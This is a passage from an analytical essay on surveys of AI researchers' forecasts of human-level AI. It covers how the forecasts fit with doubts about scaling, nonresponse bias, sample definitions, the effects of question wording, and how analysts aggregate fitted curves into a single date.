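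ESPAI's HLMI question covers every route, so the total probability is the chance that scaling is enough by 2047, plus the chance that it isn't enough but new methods succeed by then anyway. If s is the first chance, and q is the chance that new methods succeed by 2047 when scaling does not, the total is:

P = s + (1 − s) × q

Suppose a researcher thinks scaling has a 20% chance of being enough to reach human-level AI by 2047, and so would call it "unlikely" in the AAAI survey. To put the overall chance of human-level AI by then at 50%, the researcher needs to give new methods only a 37.5% chance of succeeding if scaling falls short, since 37.5% of the remaining 80% is 30 percentage points.

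That is a fairly modest expectation for new methods. Spread evenly over the 24 years from 2023 to 2047, it works out to a chance of about 2% a year. A researcher could think that the missing ideas will probably not arrive by 2047, and that scaling will probably not be enough without them, and still give HLMI an even chance by then, because it could arrive by either route.

The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 20%:

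| Chance that scaling is enough by 2047 | Chance that new methods must have if it isn't |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 40% | 17% |

A researcher who is certain that scaling current methods will fail can still give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if they think new methods have a 50% chance of achieving it by then.

A reasonable guess for s is 20%, though the AAAI result doesn't give a value directly, because 76% is a share of people and not a probability. If the 76% who said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" gave scaling a 10% chance on average, and the other 24% gave it 60%, the overall average would be 22%. The AAAI question had no deadline, and the chance that scaling succeeds by 2047 can't be higher than the chance that it ever succeeds.

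The average could also combine groups with different forecasts. If 24% of researchers believed in scaling and gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047, the other 76% would need to give it only about 37% on average for the combined figure to reach 50%. In that case, a typical researcher would doubt scaling and think HLMI by 2047 less likely than not, while a confident minority would raise the average.

Such a minority could also help explain the forecast of a 10% chance by 2027. In October 2023, four years was very little time for a new idea to appear, prove itself and lead to machines that could do every task, so much of that 10% presumably came from people who thought existing methods were close. If a fifth of respondents gave HLMI a 40% chance by 2027 and the rest gave it 2.5%, the average would be 10%.

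### Why might researchers expect new methods to arrive?

ESPAI's questions about progress in researchers' own areas provide some evidence on this. In 2023, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said it had been faster in the first. Researchers who have watched their area speed up may expect it to produce more new ideas, even without knowing what those ideas will be.

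Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, which gives another way to calculate a date. If a researcher has worked in speech recognition for ten years and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance, the remaining two thirds will take another twenty years at the same speed. Grace and colleagues made this calculation for each respondent and got a median of 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question, even though they ignored any acceleration.

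Researchers can make this calculation without an opinion about scaling. They only have to assume that the combined speed of progress from larger models and better ideas will continue, so they can arrive at a date around the middle of the century whatever they think of large language models.

Believing in scaling doesn't guarantee an early forecast either. Grace and colleagues mention the "biological anchors" forecasting model. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train a highly capable AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford that much. Growth in computing power is central to the model, but its median year was 2052, later than the ESPAI respondents' date.

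Researchers can also doubt that scaling will be enough and still think it matters. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, at least 40% rejected the claim about scaling but still saw large models as significant steps toward AGI. These researchers presumably expect the new methods to build on large models, which makes it easier to believe that those methods could succeed within a few decades.

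### Where the fit is less comfortable

The two results are easier to reconcile if respondents interpreted "current AI approaches" strictly. On that reading, someone answering in 2023 would have counted large-scale reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning as new methods, and both became important within about a year. A 37.5% chance that innovations like these would be enough for human-level AI by 2047 seems modest.

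On the broad reading, the new methods have to come from outside deep learning. The arithmetic is the same, but the 37.5% is harder to justify. A quite different kind of AI, now marginal in the field, would have to outperform people at everything in about two decades, even though deep learning had fallen short after enormous investment. A researcher could believe this, and the many AAAI respondents who thought that human-level reasoning would need a large share of symbolic techniques may have believed something like it. But believing it requires much more confidence in the alternatives than only doubting that larger models would be enough.

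Differences in definition also make the forecasts slightly harder to reconcile with the doubts about scaling. AAAI asked about AGI, usually a lower bar than HLMI, so anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should give AGI at least that much. If a researcher gives AGI a 60% chance by then and scaling a 20% chance of reaching it, new methods need a 50% chance of succeeding if scaling fails, up from 37.5% when AGI is given a 50% chance.

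With LEAP's overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and the same 20% for scaling, new methods need only a 25% chance of succeeding. There is hardly any conflict if one uses ESPAI's date for full automation of labor, which was 2116 in the 2023 round, because a researcher who doubts every current method can still expect a better one to be developed over most of a century.

All of these calculations combine answers from different people. AAAI surveyed its own community, while ESPAI was sent to researchers who had published at particular venues. The AAAI conference became one of those venues in 2023, so some people may have answered both surveys, but the published percentages don't show how each of them answered the two together. LEAP's panel extends well beyond AI researchers.

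The two surveys closest in time are from 2022. Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers in May and June, and ESPAI ran from June 12 to August 3, so the two groups had seen much the same technology. Of the language researchers, 83% rejected the statement about scaling. ESPAI respondents on average gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. If they gave scaling only a 10% chance of reaching it by then, they would have had to give new methods a 44% chance over those 38 years, or about 1.5% a year, to reach 50% overall.

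But language researchers may have been more sceptical about scaling than the machine-learning researchers who publish at NeurIPS and ICML. If so, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts conflicted less with their views on scaling. It's also possible that the people who doubted scaling most gave the latest dates for HLMI. In that case, many individual researchers were pessimistic about both, and the combination of doubt about scaling and optimism about dates exists mainly in the averages.

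## Do the people who answer represent the field?

Even in the ESPAI round with the highest response rate, about four in five invited researchers didn't reply. Results such as the 76% who doubted scaling and the estimated 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 could therefore differ from opinion in the field as a whole.

### How many people reply?

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
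| ESPAI, 2016 | About 1,600 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| Language researchers, 2022 | 6,323 who qualified | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| AAAI, published 2025 | Not given | 475 | Unknown |

These response rates are calculated differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their survey, which counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the published analysis covers 4,260, or 4% of those invited. AI Impacts compares that 4% with ESPAI's 15%, which counts everyone who answered at least one question. The rates for finished questionnaires alone are 14% for ESPAI and 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, so ESPAI's is still much higher.

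The 5% for language researchers isn't quite a response rate, because some of the 6,323 who qualified may never have seen the advertisements for the survey.

None of these rates is unusual for a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and suggested that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people should expect around 10%. That analysis is an old white paper for industry, but some recent surveys have had far lower response rates. For *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), the physics publisher IOP Publishing surveyed 30,570 researchers and heard from 348, just over 1%.

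### How far could the missing answers move a result?

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who don't reply hold different views from those who do. Its size depends on two things:

bias = share who didn't reply × (respondents' result − nonrespondents' result)

The bias from nonresponse is the share of invited people who didn't reply, multiplied by the difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' answers. Suppose 15% of the people AAAI invited had replied, as in the 2023 ESPAI, and 76% of the respondents doubted scaling. If 60% of the nonrespondents also doubted it, the bias would be 0.85 × (76 − 60), or 13.6 percentage points, and the share among everyone invited would be 62.4%. If the nonrespondents had the same views as the respondents, the bias would be zero, even with a response rate of 1%.

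Without information about the nonrespondents, we can only calculate the extremes. If none of them doubted scaling, the true share of doubters would be 0.15 × 76%, or 11.4%. If all of them did, it would be 96.4%. Doubters would no longer be a majority if about 45% or fewer of the nonrespondents doubted scaling.

| Response rate | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share | Majority disappears if the share of doubters among nonrespondents is below |
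|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% | 98.8% | 49% |
| 15% | 11.4% | 96.4% | 45% |
| 30% | 22.8% | 92.8% | 39% |
| 66% | 50.2% | 84.2% | It can't disappear |

If 76% of respondents give the same answer, the response rate therefore has to be about 66% to guarantee that they are a majority of everyone invited, whatever the non-respondents think. Some medical journals set similar thresholds. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, posted a summary of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A commenter called lilly replied that JAMA asks for more than 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%, and that nobody can rule out serious bias with a rate of 15%.

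But the extremes assume that every nonrespondent has the same opinion, which is unlikely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked lilly how large the bias might realistically be. About 40% of ESPAI respondents had given at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad. If such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano found a factor of three implausible, because the largest differences in participation that AI Impacts had measured, such as the one between academic and company researchers, were around 1.5. A factor of 1.5 in either direction would put the true share between about 30% and 50%.

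The same method works for scaling, and it doesn't require a response rate, which is convenient because AAAI's is unknown. Respondents who doubted scaling outnumbered the rest by 76 to 24, or about 3.2 to 1. To get the true ratio, one divides 3.2 by however much likelier the doubters were to answer:

- If doubters were 1.5 times as likely to answer, the true share is 68%.
- If they were twice as likely, it is 61%.
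- If they were 3.2 times as likely, it is 50% and the majority is gone.

If researchers who believe in scaling were 1.5 times as likely to answer as those who doubt it, the true share of doubters would be 83%. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 83% rejected the statement about scaling. If opinion was in fact evenly split, those who rejected it must have been 4.9 times as likely to answer as the others.

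A factor of 3.2 is large for a general questionnaire about AI research, but AAAI's respondents selected themselves twice, first by filling in the questionnaire and then by choosing to answer the questions on AGI. If doubters were 1.8 times as likely as others to take each step, they would be about 3.2 times as likely to take both. This seems unlikely, since believers had reasons to answer too, but we can't rule it out from the published figures.

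### What has ESPAI done about nonresponse?

AI Impacts has tried harder than most to get replies from people with no particular interest in the subject. In 2023 it ran a trial, offering $50 to 5% of the addresses it had collected and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts made the same offer to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Payment should reduce bias, because it gives people a reason to reply that is unrelated to their views on AI. It may also shift the mix of respondents towards students and away from well-paid company researchers. Lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each, but Grace answered that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, the response rate had fallen.

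The vague invitation made it harder for people to let their opinions on the topic affect whether they took part. They could still have guessed the topic, because the email named some of the organisers and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, which had received a lot of press attention.

Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest finished. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped question, which asked when machines could replace AI researchers. Only 73% finished the 2022 survey, so dropout is a bigger concern for that round.

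Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Company researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Women were 66% as common, though they made up about a tenth of each group. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Imbalances like these distort a result only if the groups also give different answers. Women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, both good and bad. People whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Citation counts had no significant effect on the predicted dates, but the groups compared had only 53 to 63 people, too few to detect a moderate difference.

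A rough calculation suggests that correcting for region would barely change the 2047 forecast. Of the people who answered the HLMI question and gave the region of their first degree, about 39% had studied in Asia. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share of the field was about 46%. Their dates are 11 years earlier, so raising their share by seven percentage points moves the average about 0.8 years earlier. The calculation is rough because ESPAI averages curves, not dates.

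Comparing groups in this way can't show whether people with strong opinions about HLMI were more likely to reply than others of the same sex, region and seniority, because public records don't contain those opinions. The best available evidence is how much respondents said they had thought about the subject. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% to the social impact of machines smarter than people. So enthusiasts and campaigners probably made up a small part of the sample, even if they were more likely to reply.

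### What do critics object to?

Most of the public criticism of ESPAI concerns its questions about risk. After newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of human extinction, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people AI Impacts had invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear for humanity's survival, and objected that some required respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it might happen.

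Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face didn't reply to the survey because it was a request for extra work from strangers. Mitchell suspected that surveys like this attract people who have less email to answer or a strong wish to be heard, and so more junior people. In the comparison with nonrespondents, highly cited authors replied less often, which supports the point about seniority. Mitchell also pointed out that ESPAI leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences aren't invited unless they also publish at one of ESPAI's venues, which is a separate problem from nonresponse.

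The article also noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement very concerned about the risk of AI causing extinction. Lilly, who was sympathetic to such concerns, doubted the results because they didn't match what two computer science professors had said about opinion in their field. Grace asked why such impressions would be less biased than a survey. This is a fair reply, especially since language researchers in 2022 misjudged their colleagues' views of scaling by 30 percentage points.

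Grace answered the critics in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025. People who opened the survey and left without answering could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so few can have left because of it. Grace also argued that funding for such surveys had been easy to find, which left little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Grace's strongest point is that the median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI, so people already worried about AI can't have produced that median.

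Grace concedes that some people refuse because of their opinions. The 2024 round included a link where nonrespondents could explain why they didn't take part. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they refused partly to prevent harm they expected from such research. AI Impacts considers nonresponse bias hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people far more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

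This defence is convincing on the median for risk, but it has little to do with scaling, which ESPAI doesn't ask about in this form. Fear of AI is an obvious reason someone might fill in a survey on its dangers, but a motive connected with scaling is harder to guess. Researchers who consider HLMI a confused idea may refuse to answer any survey about it, which would remove late dates and "never" from the forecasts and make the average too early. The same researchers would presumably doubt that larger models could produce AGI, so if they also avoided AAAI's AGI questions, the 76% understates the field's scepticism.

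### Who is keenest to answer?

The four groups surveyed in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) are the clearest example of selection by interest. That survey defined HLMI as AI that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than ESPAI's.

| Group | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median year for a 90% chance |
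|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates at AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
| Delegates at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 2070 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI delegates had the highest response rate and gave the earliest dates for both probabilities. They supplied 42% of all the answers, and the overall median was 2040, the same as theirs, although every other group's was 2048 or later. Someone who read only the last row would have mistaken the opinion of people who attend AGI conferences for that of the field. These delegates were also the group least typical of AI research, so a high response rate doesn't guarantee that a sample represents the field.

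Interest doesn't explain all the differences in response rates. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so those delegates knew who was asking. The Greek members received the request through a mailing list rather than a personal email, which probably made it easier to ignore.

Some people didn't answer because of their opinions. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To learn what other nonrespondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random from the philosophy delegates and the most-cited authors and pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did. Two came from the most-cited group and expected HLMI earlier than that group's median, while the third, a philosophy delegate, expected it later. Müller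 and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected later dates, but three answers are far too few to settle the matter, and none came from someone who, like Dreyfus, rejected the questionnaire.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) put the same HLMI question to a broader group, because Walsh suspected that the AGI delegates had shifted the earlier survey's forecast to a sooner date. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. Among 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, it was 2039, almost the same as for the AGI delegates. The experts' dates were about twenty years later than those in the earlier survey, even though the four years of rapid progress in deep learning between the surveys should have made them sooner. The change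 in who answered probably accounts for much of the gap, although Walsh also offered a fixed list of dates, whereas the earlier survey let people choose any year.

Walsh also describes Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey of AAAI Fellows, who are senior researchers. Of 193 Fellows, 80 (41%) replied. A quarter of those who replied said superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, would never arrive. Another 67.5% put it more than 25 years away, and none expected it within ten.

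People drawn to questions about AGI may expect human-level AI early without believing that scaling up neural networks will produce it. Among Müller and Bostrom's AGI delegates, 46% chose whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, as one of the approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors did.

### Who counts as an expert?

Even with a perfect response rate, a survey would represent only the people it invited, and surveys define an AI researcher in different ways. ESPAI defines one as someone who has recently published at a leading venue. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) used a broader definition. They collected 43,325 articles from four AI categories of an online archive of research papers, found 165,226 authors and invited 99,516 of them at random. This brought in scientists who apply AI in other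 fields and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI.

The team ran the survey for a month in the summer of 2024 and did not pay respondents. AI Impacts criticises the team for not reporting any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, for not being transparent about how it chose its population, and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. In the 2026 paper, the team explains how it found authors to survey and says it analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which may account for the exclusions. The team also acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, but it reports no comparison with nonrespondents like ESPAI's.

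The first report on the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), describes a sense of technological inevitability in AI research. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The survey didn't define AGI or specify a date or method, so this result is compatible with widespread doubt about scaling. The lead of believers over disbelievers is also fairly fragile. If believers were 2.1 times as likely as disbelievers to answer the survey, the two groups would be about equally common in the field.

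O'Donovan and colleagues also object to ESPAI's questions because they think asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty among scientists. But ESPAI's published results show very wide disagreement, so this criticism applies better to headlines that quote a single date than to the survey itself.

Academics dominate most of these samples. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and AAAI's sample was also mostly academic. This would matter a great deal if company researchers had very different opinions, but the differences that surveys have measured are mostly small:

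| Question | Company researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or a similar disaster (ESPAI 2023) | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that HLMI turns out extremely well (ESPAI 2023) | 12.75% | 10% |
| Most worried about hype (UCL) | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about the environment (UCL) | 0% | 2% |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work (UCL) | 43% | 47% |

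Company researchers in the UCL survey were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a similar share of both groups, about 3%, named existential risk as their greatest worry. Grace and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they checked made no significant difference to predicted HLMI dates. They mention region as an exception, but not whether people worked in companies or universities.

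None of these questions is about scaling, and the two groups might disagree more about that because companies have invested so heavily in it. Suppose that only half of the company researchers in AAAI's sample doubted scaling. They were 19% of the sample, so 82% of everyone else must have doubted it to produce the overall 76%. If company researchers make up 40% of the field, reweighting the answers to match lowers the total to 69%. Even if only 30% of company researchers doubted scaling, they would have to be about 65% of the field to bring the total down to 50%.

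A few people at the leading companies work with new models before their release. They may be the best placed to judge whether further scaling is working, though they also have a stake in the answer. Surveys that recruit people through their publications reach them only if they publish, and none of the surveys discussed here reports their answers separately. If they made up 2% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents, that would be 56 people, and reversing all their answers would change an overall percentage by at most two points. O'Donovan and colleagues expect insiders' views to become harder to obtain as more of the research moves to companies, which have reasons for secrecy.

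Counting how many researchers hold each view also can't show whose judgement is better. Joshua Blake, another commenter on the EA Forum, wrote that "Being an AI researcher selects for thinking AI is promising!" People who thought the field had no future mostly chose other careers, so a survey of AI researchers would miss them even if everyone invited responded.

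## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

The results of these surveys would depend on how the questions were worded even if every AI researcher replied. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, people asked to estimate probabilities put HLMI twice as far away as people asked to estimate years. Respondents also expected machines to take roughly four times as long to master every occupation as to master every task.

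### Years or probabilities?

ESPAI respondents get timing questions in one of two forms. Some give probabilities for fixed years, and others give years for fixed probabilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years group and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group. ESPAI's headline date was 2047, but it would have been about 2057 if the survey had used only the fixed-years form, or about 2040 if it had used only the other.

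The raw answers show the same effect before any curve-fitting. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answer to each question:

| Question | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
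| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Some respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a given chance of HLMI, and they answered 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Others were asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, and their answers reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40. AI Impacts assigned the two forms of the question at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs, and the form must account for nearly all of the difference.

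Wording also affects forecasts for milestones other than HLMI. ESPAI asked when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. The median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave an earlier date for a 50% chance. The gap for FAOL is much smaller than for HLMI, though the two forms can only be compared at 10%. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within 40 years in one form and within 50 in the other.

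This effect is larger than the change in opinion between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The change is still real, because both rounds used both forms. Grace and colleagues point out that even the fixed-years group's 2023 estimate of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years from both groups combined. ESPAI is therefore better for tracking changes in opinion than for estimating a date.

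Nobody has established why the fixed-years form produces later dates. People without a firm view may take hints from the numbers in the question. Another possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities form assumes HLMI will become 90% likely at some point, so respondents who doubt that it will ever arrive have no natural answer. A few seem to have entered enormous numbers, since the mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years. In the fixed-years form, these respondents could have entered three low percentages.

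*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares essentially the same two formats, using simulations and five surveys with 1,147 participants. It examines how well each format measures people's forecasting skill, using tasks from a study where forecasts could be checked against results. The ESPAI answers can't be checked this way because HLMI has never existed, so we don't know which format gives more accurate answers there. Averaging the two is therefore a compromise, and we can't assume it corrects the error in either.

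### Tasks or occupations?

The 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2116, although the two seem to be nearly the same event. Earlier rounds also had large gaps between the two dates, 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, compared with 69 years in 2023.

Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply, or that the gap could come from other differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast the automation of four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then of a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

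The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap on its own. Using ESPAI's usual method, Adamczewski found that the FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI forecast is already above 50%. If FAOL and HLMI were the same event and only this assumption separated the forecasts, respondents would have to think there was at least a 60% chance of a war, ban or other disaster stopping automation by 2051, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. Very few people are likely to think the chance is that high.

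The earlier questions about jobs seem a better explanation. Someone who has just thought about the last job to be automated, perhaps a judge or a midwife, will naturally give a late date for all jobs. "Every task" also includes the hardest task, but nothing in the HLMI question prompts respondents to think of it. If this is right, FAOL respondents may have considered their answers more carefully, though that doesn't make the answers more accurate. FAOL respondents also thought about surgeons and truck drivers, whose work is partly physical, while HLMI respondents may have pictured a computer answering questions.

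None of these explanations has been tested. ESPAI randomly assigned people to either the full set of HLMI questions or the full set of FAOL questions, so the comparison shows that some difference between the sets changed the answers, but not which one. To separate the causes, AI Impacts could give the assumption about disruption to half of each group. It could also ask half of the HLMI respondents to name the last task machines would master, and only then ask them to forecast the date for all tasks.

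Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### How do analysts turn the answers into one date?

Fitting gamma curves to the ESPAI answers and averaging them both involve choices that respondents never see.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's three points but usually not all three. It still fits typical answers well. A curve that reaches 50% after 20 years can also reach 10% after about 5 years and 90% after about 53, which almost matches the median HLMI answers in the table above. But suppose a researcher thinks HLMI will either come fairly soon or prove extremely hard, and answers 10, 20 and 500 years for the same three probabilities. A gamma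 curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 35 years, so it doesn't reflect the researcher's serious doubt that HLMI will come soon.

Adamczewski found that ESPAI's method often produced curves that matched two of a respondent's three answers but missed the 10% or 90% one. The method measures errors in percentage points, which makes some large errors look small. In one case, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The error is only about ten points, but it reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but replacing them with curves that passed through all three points hardly changed the combined forecast because most of the original fits were acceptable.

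How analysts combine the curves can matter much more. Take three invented researchers, Ada, Ben and Chloe, who give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 50 and 100 years respectively. Suppose each has the simplest kind of gamma curve, on which the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves at regular intervals. Ada then gives a 50% chance within 10 years, 75% within 20 and 87.5% within 30.

ESPAI averages the three probabilities in each year. After 34 years, Ada's probability is about 91%, Ben's 38% and Chloe's 21%, which average to 50%. An analyst who took the median instead would always get Ben's probability, because it is always between the other two.

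| Method | Years until 20% | Years until 50% | Years until 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three probabilities | 8 | 34 | 125 |
| Median of the three probabilities | 16 | 50 | 116 |

The same answers put the 50% date 34 years away using the average and 50 years away using the median. The average is earlier because it reflects how confident Ada is, while the median depends only on Ada being above Ben. Averaging the three 50% dates instead gives 53 years.

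Suppose Chloe puts the 50% date 1,000 years away instead of 100. The median doesn't change, but the average of the probabilities reaches 50% after 50 years and 80% only after 737. The average of the dates rises to 353 years. Nobody averages the dates in ESPAI because a single answer of a million years would outweigh thousands of others.

The real data have the same long tail. Using ESPAI's method, Adamczewski found that the forecast probability of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date shows that a sizeable minority think FAOL is extremely remote, but it is a poor guide to when people expect it.

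In ESPAI, using the median instead of the average made little difference to the 50% dates and mainly narrowed the range around them. Adamczewski prefers the median, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would give more weight to the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance, but this method doesn't work here because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%.

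Adamczewski also treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and gives them equal weight. The combined forecast puts the chance of automating all tasks or occupations at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Including the FAOL results, which most readers ignore, therefore moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 without any new survey answers. Combining the two questions is reasonable if they describe the same event, but harder to defend if respondents had good reasons to treat them differently.

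A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. The middle half of respondents in this combined group gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so a forecast of around 50% matches almost no one's answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in the LEAP panel's expert forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

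### Percentages or odds?

The largest effect of wording comes from research on human extinction. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in a 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Karger and colleagues, who reported on the tournament in 2023, also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5%.

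In a follow-up, the researchers gave graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, adding new ones, so we can't tell which change had the greater effect. Both could plausibly matter, because a blank percentage box encourages whole numbers from 0 to 100 and a list of freak accidents makes people think of tiny probabilities.

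In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this undermines the survey's own 5% median for extinction or something similarly bad. People who believed the chance was one in a million but felt they had to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it's hard to see why all of them would have meant a minuscule chance. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Grace also knew of only one study that had found the effect.

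These are good reasons to think the effect is weaker among AI researchers, but only an experiment with researchers could show how much weaker. The effect probably matters less for questions about scaling anyway. Few people who follow the field would put the chance that larger models lead to AGI at one in a million, and even if some did, changing their answers from 5% to practically zero would lower the group's average by at most five points.

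### What did the LEAP panel actually forecast?

Survey organisers sometimes misdescribe what they asked. In LEAP's first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

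Panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not the probability that the scenario would happen. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard compared this to an election forecast. A candidate who is predicted to get 55% of the vote could well have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

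A blogger who writes as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much the difference could matter. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The expected share is:

0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

This expert should answer 35%, although they give rapid progress only a 23% chance. An expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. The published figure could therefore be much higher than the probability the experts believed. The best answer also depends on how panelists are scored. LEAP penalises the square of the error, which makes the average of 35% the best answer. If it penalised the size of the error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the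 more likely of the two outcomes.

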